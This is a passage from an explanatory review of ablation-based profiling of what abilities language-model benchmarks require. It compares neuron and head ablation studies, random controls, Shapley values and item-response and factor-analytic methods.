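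|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 387 | 1.2 | 18.0 | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | −0.3 | 30.4 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11,483 | 2.3 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 96 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The large drop in competition mathematics already noted for Qwen3-8B also appears in the other two Qwen models, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly change. Scores on EvalPlus, a programming test, fall much less than the mathematics scores, so tasks that require written answers are not all equally affected.

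Larger random ablations do hurt programming. When the team disabled 8,576 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the drops in performance convert to Ability Impact Scores of 0.29 for MMLU, 0.39 for MGSM, 0.40 for EvalPlus and 0.56 for MATH-500. All but the MMLU score are higher than any in Kim and colleagues' table, and the multiple-choice test again has the lowest. Random damage to this same model can therefore produce a profile in which tests with written answers seem to need more ability than multiple-choice tests. The test isn't a matched control for Kim and colleagues' work, because it disables whole neurons, including parts of attention, while they zero single MLP weights.

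Sorting GSM8K problems by the number of steps in their solutions could test the fragility explanation. If general damage is responsible, random and targeted ablations should both lower accuracy most on long problems. If an ablation removes quantitative reasoning in particular, it should also lower accuracy on short problems more than a random ablation does.

### Heads and layers compared with single neurons

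Li and Subramani tested directly whether the parts of a model that matter for one task matter less for others. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing sentences like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is "Frodo"
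- finding an object's color in a short passage and choosing the matching letter
- the easier part of ARC
- the harder part of ARC

They ran the experiment at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these. At the fine level, the units were single MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208. They scored the units with two methods related to attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two paired inputs. RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the model so that the estimates come closer to the results of real patching.

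For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top 10% of units. The task's own set contains the units that appear in at least half of these lists. They set these units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

They then made two comparisons. The first used a matched random set of the model's other units as a control. It gives the necessity score introduced earlier, which is the extra accuracy lost compared with disabling the random set, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

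The second comparison was with the sets for the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy drop on task $A$ after zeroing the set for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

For example, if zeroing the addition set lowers addition accuracy by 80 points and zeroing the other sets lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 50 points. A gap of zero means that zeroing a task's own set lowers its accuracy no more than zeroing the other tasks' sets does on average.

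In the table of results, the "recurrence" column shows what share of the units listed for a typical example are also in the task's set.

| Units | Scoring method | Recurrence | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

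The first row matters most for profiling. Zeroing these heads and MLPs did far more damage than zeroing random ones, so they would pass a test against a random control. But zeroing the set for any other task did almost the same damage. A random control therefore can't establish that an ablation is specific, because zeroing parts that every task needs will also do more damage than zeroing random parts.

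The coarse sets are so similar because they contain many of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets share 17 units, 14 of which are MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's set for addition contains 24 of the model's 26 MLPs. Zeroing nearly every MLP would ruin almost any task, so the lack of specificity in this model is expected. The two remaining MLPs are too few to make a random set of the same composition, so the necessity figure for this case can't come from a fully matched control. The specificity gap isn't affected because it doesn't use the control.

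The gap for RelP also varies by model. It averages 5.4 points, but is about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

Neuron sets are much more specific, but not entirely. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and more than half of the accuracy on the color task and both parts of ARC. Zeroing another task's neurons still removed 26 to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Zeroing the sentence-completion task's own neurons did not affect its accuracy. The gaps also shrank with larger sets, averaging 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP when the team listed the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%.

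Only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example belong to the task's set, so most of the important neurons differ from one example to the next. This is a problem for profiling because zeroing a fixed list of neurons removes those that the diagnostic questions have in common, while a benchmark question may use others. The benchmark would then seem to depend on the ability less than it does.

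The two scoring methods also select different units. For the same task, their sets have a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and MLPs and 0.16 for neurons. Under EAP-IG, the sets of heads and MLPs for two different tasks have an average index of 0.56, so changing the method changed the set more than changing the task did. The two methods' sets of neurons were about equally necessary and specific, so there may be several ways to disable a task, and a list of neurons does not show where the ability is.

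One worry is that multiple-choice questions share components whatever their subject. Under RelP, the coarse sets for the color task and the two ARC tasks overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, and Li and Subramani note that these tasks share the multiple-choice format. At the neuron level, however, the color task hardly overlaps with ARC. This is mildly encouraging for Kim and colleagues' method, which uses units even smaller than neurons. But RelP and EAP-IG compare paired inputs, which cancels out some of the effect of the format, and Kim and colleagues' score includes no such comparison.

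Disabling whole attention heads can do fairly specific damage, as the five-head ablations in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* did. The paper used a sample of GSM8K problems to find mathematics heads, and disabling them also harmed performance on a separate arithmetic test. It also found "universal heads", which many abilities need. The results may differ from Li and Subramani's partly because five heads are a much smaller target than a set that includes whole MLPs.

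Li and Subramani acknowledge that none of the six tasks requires a multi-step answer and that all five models are smaller than the ones Kim and colleagues profiled. Their results may not hold for benchmarks like GSM8K or HumanEval, where general damage is most likely to look like a missing ability.

### Four broad domains

Han and colleagues measured specificity differently, by testing whether disabling one task's neurons harms other tasks in the same domain more than tasks in other domains. In their six models, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, the top 0.1% of helpful neurons for a task numbered between 1,311 and 2,523. They disabled each task's neurons, using paired values, while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, giving 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

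The table breaks down, in percentage points, the average drops reported earlier (25.9 within a domain and 2.5 across domains).

| Domain | Tasks | Its neurons disabled, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons disabled, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons disabled, its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
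| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most separate domain. The differences for social reasoning are in the same direction as the others but aren't statistically significant. The overall pattern appears in every model, with average drops of 18 to 26 points within domains and 2 to 4 points across domains.

Han and colleagues report no random ablation, but the effect across domains provides some of the same evidence. If the neurons for arithmetic were important for everything, disabling them would also hurt language and social reasoning. The drop of 2.5 points is therefore a rough estimate of general damage. It is a stricter comparison than disabling random neurons would be, because the disabled neurons matter a great deal to some task.

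The size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement values. In Qwen2.5-32B, putting in the paired values lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2 points. For the other three domains, zeroing lowered accuracy within the domain by 8.5 points (language), 3.7 points (physical reasoning) and 1.5 points (social reasoning), compared with 0.6 or 0.7 points on tasks outside the domain. Accuracy still falls more within the domain than outside it, but most of the 25.9 points comes from pushing the model toward a particular wrong answer. Kim and colleagues use zeros, so an equally small ablation in their work should have effects closer to the smaller figures.

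The separation also weakens as the ablation grows. The next table shows this for Qwen2.5-32B with paired values.

| Share of helpful neurons disabled | Drop within domains | Drop on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

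The neurons at the top of the ranking are the most specific, and going further down adds neurons that many tasks use. Kim and colleagues ablated 1.024% of weights, which isn't equivalent to 1% of neurons, but the trend suggests that a much smaller ablation might be more specific. The drops would also be smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

To check whether the questions alone produce the separation, Han and colleagues ran the same search on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 gets both versions of a pair right 77% of the time in language, but at most 9% of the time in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually prefers the same answer to both versions. Its important neurons separate language from reasoning but don't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Without the language tasks, the excess overlap within domains is only borderline significant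 ($p = 0.05$). The questions alone therefore don't produce the full separation into four domains.

The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't show what produces the structure in larger models. A model that ignores the difference between two versions has few neurons that track it, so GPT-2 would show little structure whatever the cause. The cause could be the form of the answer. Every arithmetic task ends in a number, and so do several programming tasks, so neurons that help to write a number could look like neurons for formal reasoning. The team controlled for similar wording in the questions but not in the answers. Testing arithmetic with yes-or-no questions ("Is 86 + 15 equal to 101?") would distinguish neurons that help to write numbers from neurons for formal reasoning.

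### What the two studies imply for ten narrower abilities

The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. Li and Subramani find poor specificity for heads and MLPs but good specificity for neurons, and Han and colleagues study only neurons. Both find that specificity declines as the disabled set grows. The damage to other tasks is larger in the first study, probably because its models are smaller and the sets contain a larger share of their neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average set has about 2,200 neurons, or nearly 1% of the total.

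Li and Subramani judge success by the damage to the task they used to find the neurons. A set of neurons could do well on this measure just by containing some for two-digit sums written in one format. Han and colleagues measure only the damage to other tasks. Profiling needs this second kind of result, because the weights that matter for Kim and colleagues' deduction questions have to be the ones a model uses for deduction in LogiQA.

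This kind of transfer is a problem for a list of ten narrow abilities. Formal reasoning includes nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven programming and algorithm tasks. In 126 of the 380 ordered pairs of different formal tasks, both tasks are of the same type. If the damage stayed within each type, those 126 pairs would need an average drop of about 96 points to produce the overall average of 32.0. That is hardly possible, so disabling the neurons for one type of formal task must also harm tasks of other types.

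Deductive, inductive and quantitative reasoning all fall within this one domain, so the ablation for each would probably damage the other two. A benchmark that needs only arithmetic could then get a high score for all three and appear to need a mixture of abilities. The same evidence suggests that a profile with four broad entries would be more trustworthy than one with ten.

Removing shared components could make the narrower entries more specific. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) first excluded neurons shared by several tasks. The remaining neurons mostly affected their own tasks, with less interference between tasks. Christ and colleagues applied the same principle when they used subtraction to isolate mathematics.

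### Checks that a profile needs

Four measurements would show whether the damage from an ablation is specific to the ability. The table illustrates them with invented accuracy drops, in percentage points, on diagnostic questions not used in the search.

| Test | Deduction weights zeroed | Quantitative weights zeroed | Random weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back deduction questions | 30 | 12 | 8 |
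| Held-back quantitative questions | 10 | 25 | 9 |

Zeroing the deduction weights should clearly lower accuracy on new deduction questions, and here accuracy falls by 30 points. Without a clear drop, the model still has the ability, so a low score on a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark depends on deduction.

*The off-target drop.* The same ablation should do less damage to the other nine abilities. Here it lowers quantitative accuracy by 10 points. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) made this comparison in a real experiment. Pruning the neurons most relevant to a target task brought performance on it close to zero after only 10% of the pruning, while performance on unrelated "distractor" tasks stayed fairly stable. However, the study measured performance on the distractor tasks by how similar the answers were to the original model's, which doesn't show how many remained correct.

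A matched random control disables randomly chosen weights, which should do less damage than disabling the targeted ones, both on the diagnostic questions and on every benchmark. The control has to match more than the number of weights. Kim and colleagues' importance score favors large weights, so a fair control would take weights of similar size from the same tables in the same layers. It also needs several random draws to show how much the result varies. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* used three. In that paper, a targeted ablation of one kind of attention weight in a small Gemma model cut the average length of its responses from 27.4 to 2.9, while random ablations that zeroed the same share of weights left it at 27.3, give or take 1.0.

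A stricter control would match the general damage to the model instead of the number of weights zeroed. The experimenter would zero random weights until the model predicts ordinary text as badly as the targeted model does, then compare the two on the benchmark. If the targeted model still does worse, general loss of skill is unlikely to explain the difference. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* proposes this comparison for its own work, along with testing several sizes of ablation.

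The table shows a double dissociation, in which each test's score drops more under its own ablation than under the other one. Fragility and severity alone can't produce this pattern. If each drop were $f_b s_a$, the first row would require the deduction ablation to be more severe than the quantitative one, and the second row would require the reverse.

The published scores contain some possible double dissociations between benchmarks. On GSM8K, the model gives about 27 fewer correct answers with analogical reasoning disabled than with temporal reasoning disabled. On HumanEval, it solves about 14 fewer problems with temporal reasoning disabled than with analogical reasoning disabled, assuming the intact model solves 60% of them. Each gap is around two standard errors by the earlier rule of thumb. But there are about 2,000 ways to combine two abilities with two benchmarks, so a few such patterns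 should appear by chance. Even a real double dissociation would show only that the two ablations do different kinds of damage. Identifying the damage as a loss of analogical or temporal reasoning would still require the diagnostic questions.

These checks would add little to the computation a profile needs. Testing ten ablated models on 500 held-back questions for each of ten abilities requires 50,000 short answers, about half as many as testing the intact model and the ten ablated ones on HellaSwag. Ten random ablations would roughly double the number of benchmark runs but need no new search. Kim and colleagues report that zeroing the weights takes about five minutes on a single chip.

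## What a drop says about the benchmark, and how other methods can check it

If zeroing a model's deduction weights lowers its score on a logic benchmark by more than noise, and random ablations do much less damage, the model must be using something in those weights to answer the questions. This doesn't prove that the benchmark tests deduction, because the weights might do something other than deduction, and another model might answer the same questions differently. A small drop is no easier to interpret, because the model may have a second way to reach the answer.

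### Different models can answer in different ways

Kim and colleagues describe a profile as the fingerprint of one benchmark with one model, but they state their findings as facts about benchmarks. This assumes that different models solve the same questions in similar ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption on three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE). One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". All three models rank the right name above the wrong one at least 99.6% of the time, although OLMoE often ranks some other word above both.

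Xu sorted attention heads by the words they attend to, then replaced the outputs of one group at a time with their averages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Heads disabled | Pythia (intact: 90.4%) | OLMo (intact: 87.8%) | OLMoE (intact: 58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads that attend to the recipient's name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
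| Heads that attend to the giver's name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different group. Xu repeated the experiment with three other tasks: naming a year later than a given one, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Among the 12 combinations of task and model, no two had both the same main cause and a similar effect size.

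These tasks are tiny and the models are small. Xu also compared mechanisms rather than abilities, so all three models could need the same ability, such as keeping track of who did what, and carry it out with different heads. But agreement between models needs evidence, which Kim and colleagues' similarity scores don't provide because unrelated profiles could score just as high.

Some models also have parts that Llama lacks. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies a Qwen model and a Falcon model that combine attention with a second pathway that carries information along the text. Disabling attention lowered their HellaSwag scores by 17.5 and 14.3 points, while disabling the other pathway lowered both by about 25 points. A profile of Llama can't show what HellaSwag requires of such a model.

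### A second route to the answer

In Pythia, the heads that attend to the recipient's name look irrelevant when disabled alone. Accuracy rose by 7 points without them, and disabling random heads in the same layers also raised it, by 2.7 points on average. Disabling the heads that attend to the giver's name lowered accuracy by 33 points. Disabling both groups lowered it by 53 points, rather than the 26 expected if the two effects simply added up.

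So the recipient heads matter, but only when the giver heads are missing. Someone who disabled one group at a time would have concluded that Pythia doesn't use the recipient heads for this task. The same could happen with a whole ability. If a model can answer a science question either by recalling the fact or by reasoning it out, disabling recall may not lower its score.

Xu adds that disabling both groups reverses the model's preference, so the wrong name scores higher. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the hidden dependence. The average gap between the two names' scores went from 4.00 in favor of the right name to 0.47 in favor of the wrong one, which is closer to no preference than to a real one. General damage could also shrink the gap toward zero, so the joint ablation needs its own control that disables the same number of randomly chosen heads.

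### Ability Impact Scores are not shares

The scores in a benchmark profile can't be read as the share of the benchmark that tests each ability. Shares would add up to 1, but Kim and colleagues' ten scores add up to 0.13 for LogiQA, 0.21 for ARC and 1.93 for HumanEval.

An invented example shows how such totals arise. A model has two abilities, A and B, and answers every question on a test that requires written answers. It gets a question wrong if it lacks an ability the question requires.

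| What the questions need | AIS with A disabled | AIS with B disabled | AIS with both disabled | Sum of the single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question needs both A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either A or B is enough for every question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half need only A, half need only B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half need both, and either is enough for the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

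When questions need several abilities at once, each question counts toward several scores and the total can exceed 1. This could explain HumanEval's total, but it could also be that all ten ablations do similar general damage. LogiQA's low total could mean that the test needs none of the ten abilities, that the model has other ways to reach the answers, or that each ablation removed only a small part of the ability it targeted.

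Dividing each score by the total would make the scores add up to 1, but they still wouldn't be shares of the benchmark. ARC would be described as "19% analogical reasoning", even though disabling the weights for analogies removes only 4% of the model's margin over chance.

Disabling A and B together distinguishes the first two rows. The joint score is 1 below the sum of the single scores when questions need both abilities, and 1 above it when either is enough. The last two rows have identical scores, so distinguishing them requires looking at which questions the model fails. The two ablations make it fail different questions if half the questions need only A and half need only B, but the same questions in the last row.

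Overlapping lists of weights can produce the first pattern even when the questions don't need both abilities. If the searches for A and B select the same weights, disabling both does no more damage than disabling one. Experimenters should report how much the lists overlap before interpreting a joint ablation.

### Shapley values and their cost

The Shapley value is a standard way to turn joint effects into shares. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compares it to splitting an office's energy bill according to how much each person uses. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) treats the units of a neural network as the members of the group and the network's performance as the winnings. For profiling, the members would be the $n$ abilities. If $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy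 when only the abilities in the set $S$ are intact, the Shapley value of ability $a$ is

$$\phi_a = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the abilities. In words, one disables the abilities one after another, notes how much accuracy falls when $a$ goes, and averages this over every possible order.

Two groups of heads in Pythia provide a real example. Disabling the recipient heads first raises accuracy by 7 points, but disabling them after the giver heads lowers it by 20, taking the total loss from 33 points to 53. Their Shapley value is the average of the two effects, a loss of 6.5 points. Disabling the giver heads lowers accuracy by 33 points if they go first and 60 if they go second, for an average of 46.5. The two values add up to 53, the loss from disabling both groups.

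This adding up is one of the rules that define the Shapley value. Another rule gives zero to an ability that makes no difference in any combination. Shapley values improve on single ablations because the recipient heads no longer look irrelevant. But the values are 0.5 for each ability in all four rows of the invented example, so they can't show whether questions need both abilities or just one. They should accompany the joint results rather than replace them.

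Ten abilities have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, whereas Kim and colleagues ran 11 versions of each model. At their rate of five minutes per ablation, zeroing the weights for every combination would take about 85 hours on one chip, and the model would have to write about 168,000 programs for HumanEval instead of 1,800. Researchers can reduce the work by sampling. Disabling the abilities one at a time in 20 random orders would require at most 182 versions.

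Damage to the models is a bigger problem than the compute required. Disabling five abilities zeroes up to 5% of the MLP weights, and the model may hardly work at all afterward. In Ji and colleagues' tests, disabling less than 4% of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons at random ruined it. An average over all combinations would therefore mostly describe broken models. Testing pairs makes more sense. There are 45 pairs, and disabling both abilities in a pair zeroes at most about 2% of the MLP weights.

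Shapley values could also help find components. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reports that in an image-recognition network, removing the ten neurons with the highest Shapley values for recognizing carousels cut accuracy on carousels to 20%, while removing ten chosen by another method, conductance, cut it only to 64%. The Shapley method accounts for interactions between neurons, so it is less likely to miss neurons that can replace one another. Its main drawback is again the computation it requires.

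### Whether the label is right

Researchers name an ability after the questions they used to find its weights. To decide which of two meetings ends later, a model has to read a passage, keep track of two people, add durations, compare the results and choose an option. Weights that help with any of these steps could be on the list for temporal reasoning. That list has the fourth-highest score on HumanEval, 0.243, though few programming problems are about dates or meetings. Programming may require knowing which step comes first, or the weights may just help the model read instructions.

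Xu's results for OLMoE show how easily heads can be mislabeled. On three of the four tasks (years, sequences and cities), the most important heads were those that attend to the previous token. An experimenter who had only the questions about years might have labeled them heads for comparing numbers, and then concluded that the cities task, which involves remembering where someone lives, also requires comparing numbers.

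Removing shared components doesn't always solve this. Li and Subramani took the sets of heads and MLPs for two tasks and separated the components in both sets from those in only one. Even the components in only one task's set were not strongly specific to that task.

A better way to test a label is to change one feature of the questions at a time. If the label is "temporal reasoning", one could write new questions about time that require written answers, to see whether the drop depends on the multiple-choice format. One could also keep the passages about meetings but ask who attended, which requires the same reading but no reasoning about time. If the label is right, the ablation should lower accuracy a lot on the new questions about time and little on the questions about who attended. On the benchmark itself, accuracy should fall most on questions that involve an order of events.

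An easier check is to see whether disabling the same parts also lowers scores on a second dataset on the same subject. It did for the mathematics heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, but two such datasets can share a format, so both drops could come from the format rather than the subject.

### Inferring abilities from many models' answers

Other methods avoid the model's internals altogether. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses multidimensional item response theory, a technique from psychological testing. The usual form of the model gives the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

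$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_{j1}\theta_{i1} + a_{j2}\theta_{i2} - d_j)}},$$

where $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$ are the model's strengths in two abilities, $a_{j1}$ and $a_{j2}$ measure how much each ability helps on the question, and $d_j$ is its difficulty. Nobody tells the program what the abilities are. It looks for the values that best explain which models got which questions right.

The data came from 100 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly some of the benchmark scores correlate with each. Lower values on the safety dimension happen to mean greater safety, so a correlation near −1 means that a benchmark tracks safety closely.

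| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

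BBQ and WMDP are safety benchmarks, but their scores align with reasoning. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by confusing who did what, without any prejudice about age. WMDP's questions cover subjects such as biological agents, and models score better for *not* providing the answer. More capable models therefore score worse, and a weak model can look safe because it knows little.

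BenchMIRT predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a prediction based on the model's average score on that benchmark. It can also find different kinds of question within one benchmark. For example, HarmBench's requests for copyrighted lyrics have much less to do with safety than its other questions.

The dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included. With six reasoning and ten safety benchmarks, it isn't surprising that the analysis found reasoning and safety dimensions, and the result doesn't show that reasoning is a single ability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) combines a general ability with separate abilities for each domain, and its analysis of MMLU suggests that one general ability may not be enough. *SkillEval* (2026) uses cognitive diagnosis models, another technique from psychological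 testing, to estimate a model's proficiency in individual skills.

Factor analysis works with the scores on whole benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* arranges the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks in a table, $\Pi$, and approximates it as

$$\Pi = \Theta\Lambda^{\top} + \epsilon,$$

where $\Theta$ contains each model's strength in a few skills, $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, which say how strongly each task reflects each skill, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the skills don't explain. Eight skills accounted for at least 62% of the variation on every task. They were fairly stable. Leaving out 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees, although extracting six or seven skills instead of eight changed them much more.

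The names of the eight skills are less certain, because language models chose them after reading summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The skills also fit newer models less well. When the team derived them from 48 older models and applied them to newer ones, the error was three to four times as large.

Both methods can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every model in the sample reads English equally well, reading can't appear as a separate ability, even though every question requires it. An ablation could reveal that dependence. Two skills that always improve together will also look like one, even if they rely on different parts of the model.

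### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, started from the questions instead and wrote 18 scales for rating the demands a question makes, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. On each scale, 0 means no demand and 5 or more means very high demand. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with the consensus of five people.

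The team also used the ratings to measure models' abilities. They sorted the questions by their level on one scale, left out those with a higher level on another, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate. The model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the natural sciences scale is 4.3. Unlike a factor score, this number doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison.

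The team tested the ratings by using them to predict which questions 15 real models would get right. They measured the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher prediction than one it got wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A Llama model that the team trained to predict directly from the question text did equally well on familiar kinds of question, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

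One scale, called volume, reflects how long a competent person would need to do the task. It separates a question that requires difficult arithmetic from one that requires ten easy sums. Checking whether the drops in accuracy are larger on high-volume questions or on questions that demand more of a particular skill would help distinguish general damage from a missing ability.

Like the people who sorted the ARC questions, GPT-4o can only rate the abilities a question appears to require, and a model may use different ones to answer it. Successful predictions make it more likely that the ratings measure something real, but a question's difficulty can be predictable even if the model solves it in an unexpected way.

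### Where the methods agree

Few benchmarks have both ablation profiles and results from these other methods. Among those that do, the results agree most clearly on HellaSwag. The factor analysis groups it with tests of sentiment and paraphrase under general language understanding, and its scores are among the easiest to predict from scores on other tasks. Kim and colleagues' ten scores for it are all between 0.024 and 0.041, with no sign that commonsense matters more than the other abilities. Models can also answer many of its questions from the endings alone. These results suggest that HellaSwag mostly tests a general command of language, although the ten similar scores could also mean that the ablations damaged the model in a general way.

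The two methods may agree only by coincidence that GSM8K depends partly on knowledge. Kim and colleagues found the largest drop after disabling long-term knowledge. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, GSM8K has a loading of 0.46 on specialist knowledge and 0.39 on precision. Squaring these loadings gives the share of the variation each skill explains, 21% and 15%, so at least another quarter must come from the other six skills. But the knowledge skill comes mainly from medical, legal and science tests, whose facts are of little use in grade-school word problems. GSM8K may load on this skill because larger models both know more and calculate better. In Kim and colleagues' results, the drop from disabling long-term knowledge is larger than the drop from disabling quantitative reasoning by only about 22 of 1,319 problems, a difference that could be noise.

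Among the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues rated, the closest to LogiQA is a civil service exam of the kind LogiQA comes from. The exam is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Kim and colleagues similarly report that LogiQA depends on more than deduction. The ratings are better evidence for this, because the LogiQA profile consists of differences of a few questions. The ratings can't confirm LogiQA's high score for temporal reasoning, because none of the 18 scales is about time. Analogical and inductive reasoning share a scale, which fits the doubts about treating them as separate abilities.

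BenchMIRT shares almost no benchmarks with the ablation profiles. It includes BBH, which has versions of the Logical Deduction puzzles, but Ai2 gives only one result for all of BBH. BenchMIRT does agree with the factor analysis about BBQ, which has a loading of 0.73 on a skill that it shares with MMLU and tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

It would therefore be worth testing an ablated model on BBQ. If BBQ scores depend on reasoning, zeroing reasoning weights should lower them more than zeroing the same number of random weights. On WMDP, disabling biological knowledge should instead raise the safety score, because wrong answers count as safer. A negative Ability Impact Score on WMDP would then be a sign that the ability matters.

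### Newer and closed models

Ablation requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to profile models that companies offer only through an app or an API. The other methods need only a model's answers, so Zhou and colleagues could measure OpenAI's o1, and the factor analysis could include versions of Gemini.

The ten-ability profiles cover three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024, and ten benchmarks from 2018 to 2022. None of these models was trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Zhou and colleagues found that such training mainly improves logic, arithmetic, picking out relevant information and reasoning about other people's minds, while knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. A reasoning model might therefore rely on different abilities from an older model of the same size on the same benchmark.

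*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) comes closest to a profile of reasoning models. It reports ablations on two Qwen models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Each ablation disabled between five and ten attention heads. The "reasoning heads" had become active during the reasoning training, the "base heads" were active only before it, and the "trivia heads" were identified with a test of factual recall. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a difficult four-choice science test.

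| Model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Reasoning heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Base heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
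| 7 billion parameters | Reasoning heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | Base heads | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | Trivia heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 79.5% |

The small model seems to depend on its trivia heads for everything, while the larger one seems not to depend on them at all. The small model's collapse looks like the loss of a few indispensable components rather than of factual knowledge, because a model that had lost only facts would still guess some GPQA answers correctly. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the larger model's rise from 40.0% to 53.3% is four problems. An Ability Impact Score would be meaningless for the small model on GPQA, where it scores below chance even when intact.

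As of December 2026, nobody appears to have profiled newer models on all ten abilities, or published a replication or critique of Kim and colleagues' work. Han and colleagues ran ablations on models of up to 123 billion parameters, so size alone isn't the obstacle. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, finding the weights for all ten abilities takes roughly 33 hours on a single A100 chip. The code and many newer models of that size are freely available.
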